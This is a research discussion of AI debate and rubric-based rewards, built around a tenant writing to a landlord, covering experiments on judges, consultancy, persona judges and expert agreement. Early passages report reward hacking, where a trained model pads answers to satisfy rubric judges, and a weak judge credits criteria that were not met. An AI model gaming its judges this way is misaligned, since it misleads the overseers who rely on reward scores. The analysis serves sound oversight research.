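The rubric's weakness is whatever it leaves out. A three-page email could meet all four criteria and score 1, though the tenant would never send it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found this problem on a large scale in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, when they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medical and scientific questions. Three of the strongest models available judged the trained model's answers against the original model's. On medical questions, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model for 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original for 78.4%.

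On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. The rubrics are a likely reason. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. It is easier to list what an answer should include than every way it could become bloated or misleading. The evidence is correlational, and judges without a rubric have their own preferences, but all three judges agreed on the direction of these changes.

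That result came from training with a fairly accurate judge. A weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, caused a further problem by giving answers credit for criteria they had not met. At each stage of training, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that GPT-4o-mini judged the model to have newly met. On medical questions, the share of these that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the more accurate judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was to give full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, such as naming a date for the repair without saying how long the heating had been off.

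An opponent could object to the three-page email even if nobody had put length on a list. It could also raise a point that applies only to this tenant, such as the email's mention of a lodger whom the lease doesn't allow. But an opponent that can raise any point can also raise bad ones, as Kenton and colleagues' critic did when it complained about real and complex numbers. A fixed list at least prevents a critic from inventing a new standard after reading the draft.

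Several recent methods make a rubric's criteria less fixed. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each training step, so the model doesn't train against the same list every time. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for and repairs faults in rubrics before training. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors, while keeping the original requirements. These changes help a rubric catch some of the new faults that an opponent in a debate could point out.

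*Rubric Dropout* measures reward hacking by having a stronger judge from another model family regrade the answers that the training judge has scored. A large gap between the two judges' scores shows that the model has learned to please the training judge in particular. But this comparison doesn't settle whose standard the rubric expresses. If both judges like long, formal emails, there will be no gap, even if the tenant wanted three friendly lines.

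Developers could combine the two approaches by letting an opponent propose additions to the tenant's list instead of arguing for a verdict. The opponent might point out that the list has no criterion for length and suggest a limit of ten lines. The tenant could accept or reject the suggestion in a few seconds. If a rater decided instead, the rater's tastes could also affect the reward through the new criterion.

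## Measuring success without an answer key

A rater's tastes can enter the reward through a verdict or a rubric, so developers need a way to tell whether training produces better emails for tenants or only emails that raters like. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* explains that developers want debate for problems that have no other source of truth, because if they had one, they would train models on it directly. This leaves them unable to measure whether a debate reached the right answer. Irving and Askell suggest starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judges don't, then moving towards questions about values.

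*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes debates that people held at OpenAI in 2019 about tricky physics problems, such as whether the water level changes when an ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time within 10 minutes, which makes sense only if there is one right answer. Several promising questions turned out to be underspecified, which the researchers noticed only when they tried to write the dishonest side's argument and found a reasonable case for it. They hoped to repair such questions by changing the set-up. Changing a tenant's request in the same way would remove the vagueness that the experiment is supposed to study.

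### Tests that need only part of an answer

Experimenters can invent cases in which they already know part of the answer. Suppose they invent a tenant with a newborn who must have the heating back within three days. The debaters read this in the tenant's messages, while the judge sees only the one-line request and whatever the debaters quote. If Draft B names no date, it doesn't meet the tenant's need. If half the judges choose Draft A without a debate and 85% choose it after one, the debate has brought the constraint to their attention. Other invented tenants should have no newborn, and debaters should be free to claim that they do. Otherwise, a judge could score well by believing every claim about a baby.

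This design tests whether debate conveys a decisive fact about the user to someone who didn't know it. The experimenters chose that fact and made it decisive, but most tenants have no such constraint and must weigh speed against goodwill. A judge who is good at spotting a decisive fact, such as a newborn, may be bad at guessing how much speed and goodwill each matter to a tenant.

Experimenters can also change a detail that shouldn't affect the outcome. Irving and Askell call the source of truth in the résumé study "partial". Nobody knows whether an employer should have called a particular applicant, but most people agree that the answer shouldn't depend on the applicant's name. Experimenters could likewise run a debate about a landlord email twice, changing only the tenant's surname.

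This gives a minimum error rate without any answer key. Suppose the verdict changes in 20 out of 100 pairs of debates. If one draft really is better for each tenant, one verdict in each of those 20 pairs must be wrong, so at least 20 of the 200 verdicts are wrong. In general, if a share $f$ of the pairs change,

$$\text{error rate} \ge \frac{f}{2}$$

To blame the surname, the experimenters would also have to repeat some debates with no change at all, because some verdicts change anyway.

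Counting changed verdicts doesn't give a maximum error rate. A judge who always picked Draft A would never change a verdict and could still be wrong about nearly half the tenants. The experimenters must also decide which features are irrelevant. A surname clearly is, but an email's length matters to some tenants. Irving and Askell add that the employers in the résumé study didn't know they were part of an experiment. Judges in a debate would know, and might be more careful about names than they are at work.

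### Slower judges, and users looking back

A third approach compares the verdict with that of an expert or a judge who has much more time. It works well for questions about a text, because a careful reader's answer is a good standard for judging a hurried reader's. Michael and colleagues took their questions from a set in which most readers with 45 seconds to look at the story chose the wrong answer, while every reader with unlimited time chose the right one.

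When judging a tenant's email, a housing lawyer can tell whether Draft A cites the right law, and a rater who spends a whole day on the case may notice that the landlord is abroad. Neither learns the tenant's priorities by working longer, so it is more useful to give the extra time to the tenant. Expertise also needs checking, since Irving and Askell cite evidence that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts.

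The tenant could also say a month later whether they are glad they sent the email. This comes closest to measuring what the assistant is supposed to achieve, but luck affects the answer, since the landlord may have repaired the heating quickly only because a plumber happened to be free. The tenant also never finds out what the other draft would have done. Experimenters could address both problems by randomly choosing whether each willing tenant sends the draft that won the debate or the one that lost, so that luck affects both groups about equally. However, half the tenants would then send an email that the experimenters had some reason to think was worse, which is acceptable for a dripping tap but not for a threatened eviction.

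Experience may also change what the tenant wants. A tenant who gets an angry reply may start to value goodwill more, and their regret would then reflect a priority they didn't have when they made the request. So it's worth asking the tenant both before and after the landlord replies.

### Verdicts that settle or flip

Experimenters can also let a debate continue after the verdict and see whether the judge changes sides. The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment gave a probability for each answer on every turn and decided when to stop. Their score was

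$$S = \log_2(p) - 0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the probability they finally gave the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times they continued the debate. Stating their true belief gave them the best expected score, and each extra round cost them a little. In 33% of the mistakes, the judge had stopped after a single round or just after changing their mind, so neither debater could answer the judge's final reasoning. A developer could therefore require at least one more round after any change of mind before using the verdict as a reward.

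Swapping the order of the speeches or drafts is another version of the surname test, with the same minimum error rate. It would reveal the second-speaker advantage that *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found.

A verdict that survives all this may still be wrong. Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to judge debates from the point of view of someone with a false belief about the subject. It was right 13.1% of the time before the debates and 8.1% afterwards. When they gave it a true belief instead, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. In both cases, the debate moved the model slightly further towards its starting position. A judge who likes blunt emails might likewise become more confident in the blunt draft with each round of debate.

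### Human judges with opposing beliefs

The closest human studies have used disputed facts. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. The participants judged 121 claims, including one that homemade cloth masks filter out less than surgical masks. Experts had checked the claims against scientific articles.

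Participants gave an answer and a confidence rating, then took part in three rounds of debate or consultancy and answered again. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, who had sources to cite, and the judges could ask questions. There were 448 sessions of each kind, lasting about 11 minutes on average.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
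| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate beat consultancy by 15.2 percentage points among mainstream judges but by only 4.7 among sceptics, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.2). Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about 7 points, and its lead was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy. These judges went from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of their consultancies, compared with 8.6% of their debates.

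Debate also made the judges' confidence more informative, though not by much. The Brier score is the average squared difference between someone's stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Debate judges scored 0.231 and consultancy judges 0.335. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. The comparison is rough, because participants may not have treated a confidence rating from 0 to 100 as a probability.

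Carro and colleagues avoided one weakness of this design by having each participant judge only one debate, so that nobody could learn from earlier ones. They ran five experiments with 507 people, covering ten scientific and technological developments such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of normal biological molecules). The judges' final accuracy of 57.6% is better evidence than their gain of 16 points after debate, which was larger than the 7 points in the COVID-19 study. These judges started below chance, and people who simply guessed again would have risen to 50%.

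In another experiment, people read a debate about one question and then answered a related question. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. Pooling independent verdicts seemed more promising. When the researchers grouped judges and gave confident ones more weight, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Pooling verdicts helps only when all the judges are looking for the same fact.

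### What model judges add

The model judges in the same study mostly gained little. Without assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and most of these models probably knew the relevant facts from their training data. By that reasoning, even a very capable model judge could learn something from debaters who had read the tenant's inbox, because the inbox isn't in any training data.

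Rahman and colleagues tested whether a model could stand in for a particular human judge. They gave GPT-4o a persona for each participant, with the person's age, gender, education, politics, beliefs about COVID-19 and the type of area they lived in. When the debaters also knew the persona, GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. The researchers conclude that judges with personas could be useful for supervising stronger models.

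However, in debate, the personas did not make the model better at imitating the participants. The model gave the same verdict as the person 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one. Two judges who were right 78.5% and 70.1% of the time and made unrelated mistakes would agree on about 61% of claims just because both were often right. So the personas captured little of what was distinctive about each person's verdicts. This matters a great deal if the model is supposed to choose the email a particular tenant would choose, but hardly at all if the developer wants to know which claims about masks are true. A record of the tenant's past choices might work better than a list of demographic details, but this study didn't test one.

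### Contested facts and contested priorities

After debate, mainstream and sceptical judges were right almost equally often. This is good news for questions of fact, because a claim about masks is true or false whoever judges it, so any judge who moves towards the truth has improved.

For questions about priorities, the same convergence could be a bad sign. When the news about the two unanswered emails lowered the break-even weight from 0.71 to 0.45, the tenant with a weight of 0.6 switched to the firm draft, while the tenant with a weight of 0.3 kept the friendly one. The debate helped both tenants, but an experimenter who counted agreement as success would record a failure because they agreed before the debate and disagreed after it.

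The two kinds of question therefore need different measures. Experimenters can score beliefs about the landlord against what the landlord did, and should expect tenants to agree more as they learn more. They have to score the choice of draft separately for each tenant, but they can still check whether choices respond sensibly to facts. News about the unanswered emails should change the choices of only those tenants whose weights lie between 0.45 and 0.71. If a debate also persuades the tenant with a weight of 0.3 to send the firm draft, it has changed more than that tenant's beliefs about the landlord.

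A reader commenting on the write-up by Barnes and colleagues made a related point. Some arguments, such as whether viruses are alive, end when people realise that the definition is vague and stop needing an answer. But a choice between two actions remains even if neither is clearly right, because the person still has to do one of them.

### How often experts agree

A developer needs to know how often people agree with one another before deciding whether a judge agrees with them often enough. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, asked professionals from 44 occupations to compare a human expert's work, such as a legal document or slide deck, with an AI model's. The open part of the collection has 220 tasks, and a comparison took more than an hour on average.

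Each expert scored a comparison 1 if the model's work was better, 0 if the human's was better and 0.5 for a tie. For two experts with scores $H_1$ and $H_2$, agreement is the average of

$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

so a tie against a win counts as half agreement. The average was 70.8%. Tossing coins would give 50%.

That figure can be turned into a ceiling for any judge. Ignore ties, and suppose that on every task the same share $p$ of experts prefers the more popular piece of work. Two random experts then agree with probability

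$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which equals 70.8% when $p$ is about 0.82. A perfect judge of majority opinion would therefore match any one expert about 82% of the time. If some tasks are clear and others split the experts evenly, the ceiling is lower, and could be as low as 71%. A debate judge who matched a single expert 75% of the time might have little room to improve.

Agreement could easily be lower for emails to landlords than for these tasks. Experts considered 89% of the tasks well specified, but a one-line request about broken heating is not. Agreement was also lowest for the most capable models, because experts found it harder to tell their work from a human professional's, and two drafts by the same assistant may be even more alike.

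People agree much more when the question is narrower. *MKA* (2026), which tests AI agents on professional tasks, used the same measure of agreement for individual pass-or-fail criteria, such as whether a calculated value was within a tolerance, and found that human raters agreed 99.8% of the time. Near-perfect agreement is unsurprising because the researchers had selected factual, quantitative and structural requirements. The tasks differ from those in *GDPval*, but the contrast suggests that much of the experts' disagreement comes from weighing strengths against weaknesses rather than from failing to notice them.

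The 82% ceiling applies to a judge who doesn't know whose opinion they are trying to match. A judge who knew that a certain expert cared most about layout could do better, and so could one who had read a tenant's old messages. Tenants' own inconsistency also limits how well a judge can do. If tenants who choose twice give the same answer 85% of the time, then by the same formula, even a judge who knew each tenant's usual choice would match a single answer at most 92% of the time.

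### An experiment with real tenants

An experiment could recruit 400 tenants who need to email their landlord about something that can wait a week, such as a dripping tap or a late deposit. Each tenant writes a one-line request and shares earlier messages to and from the landlord, with names removed. An assistant then writes a firm draft and a friendly one of similar length, and a housing adviser corrects any legal mistakes.

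The tenant sets the standard. The adviser first writes a page of neutral facts about the tenant's rights and how landlords tend to respond. The tenant reads it and chooses a draft, then chooses again a week later, before sending either, with the drafts in the opposite order. Judges try to match the second choice, and comparing it with the first shows how consistent tenants are. Tenants never see the debate, so the debaters can't win by persuading the person who sets the standard.

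Raters, who are not the tenants, say which draft they think the tenant would choose after learning the facts. For every request, two new raters work in each of four conditions, and all raters have the same time limit.

| Condition | What the rater reads besides the request and the drafts |
|---|---|
| Drafts only | Nothing |
| Messages | All the tenant's earlier messages |
| Consultancy | One model's case for a randomly chosen draft, with quotations from the messages |
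| Debate | Two models' cases for opposite drafts, with quotations from the messages |

The important comparison is between debate and the messages condition. If debate beats the drafts-only condition but not the messages condition, the raters may have benefited from seeing parts of the inbox, and the arguments may have added nothing. The design requires 3,200 verdicts, or about 590 hours of work if each takes the 11 minutes that Rahman and colleagues reported.

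The debaters must also be trying hard to win. Irving and Askell warn that if the debaters are unpractised, honesty could win only because nobody has yet learned to lie well. To make the debaters more persuasive without training a model, the experimenters could have each one write 16 versions of every speech and use the version that a separate model judge rates most persuasive.

The main outcome is how often raters match the tenant's second choice. Even with only one verdict counted per request, 400 requests give about an 85% chance of detecting a rise in that rate from 60% to 70%. Experimenters should report this separately for tenants who chose the less popular draft. Suppose 60% of tenants choose the friendly draft, and debate raises the raters' accuracy for them from 75% to 90% but lowers it for the others from 50% to 35%. Overall accuracy would rise from 65% to 68%, although four tenants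 in ten would be much worse off.

The result would count against debate if raters who read debates matched the tenants no more often than raters who read the messages. It would be worse if the debates also made the two raters agree with each other more, for example if agreement rose from 66% to 85% while both groups matched the tenants 65% of the time. The debates would then have made the verdicts more consistent by drawing raters towards tastes they shared, and a developer who checked only agreement would mistake this for progress.
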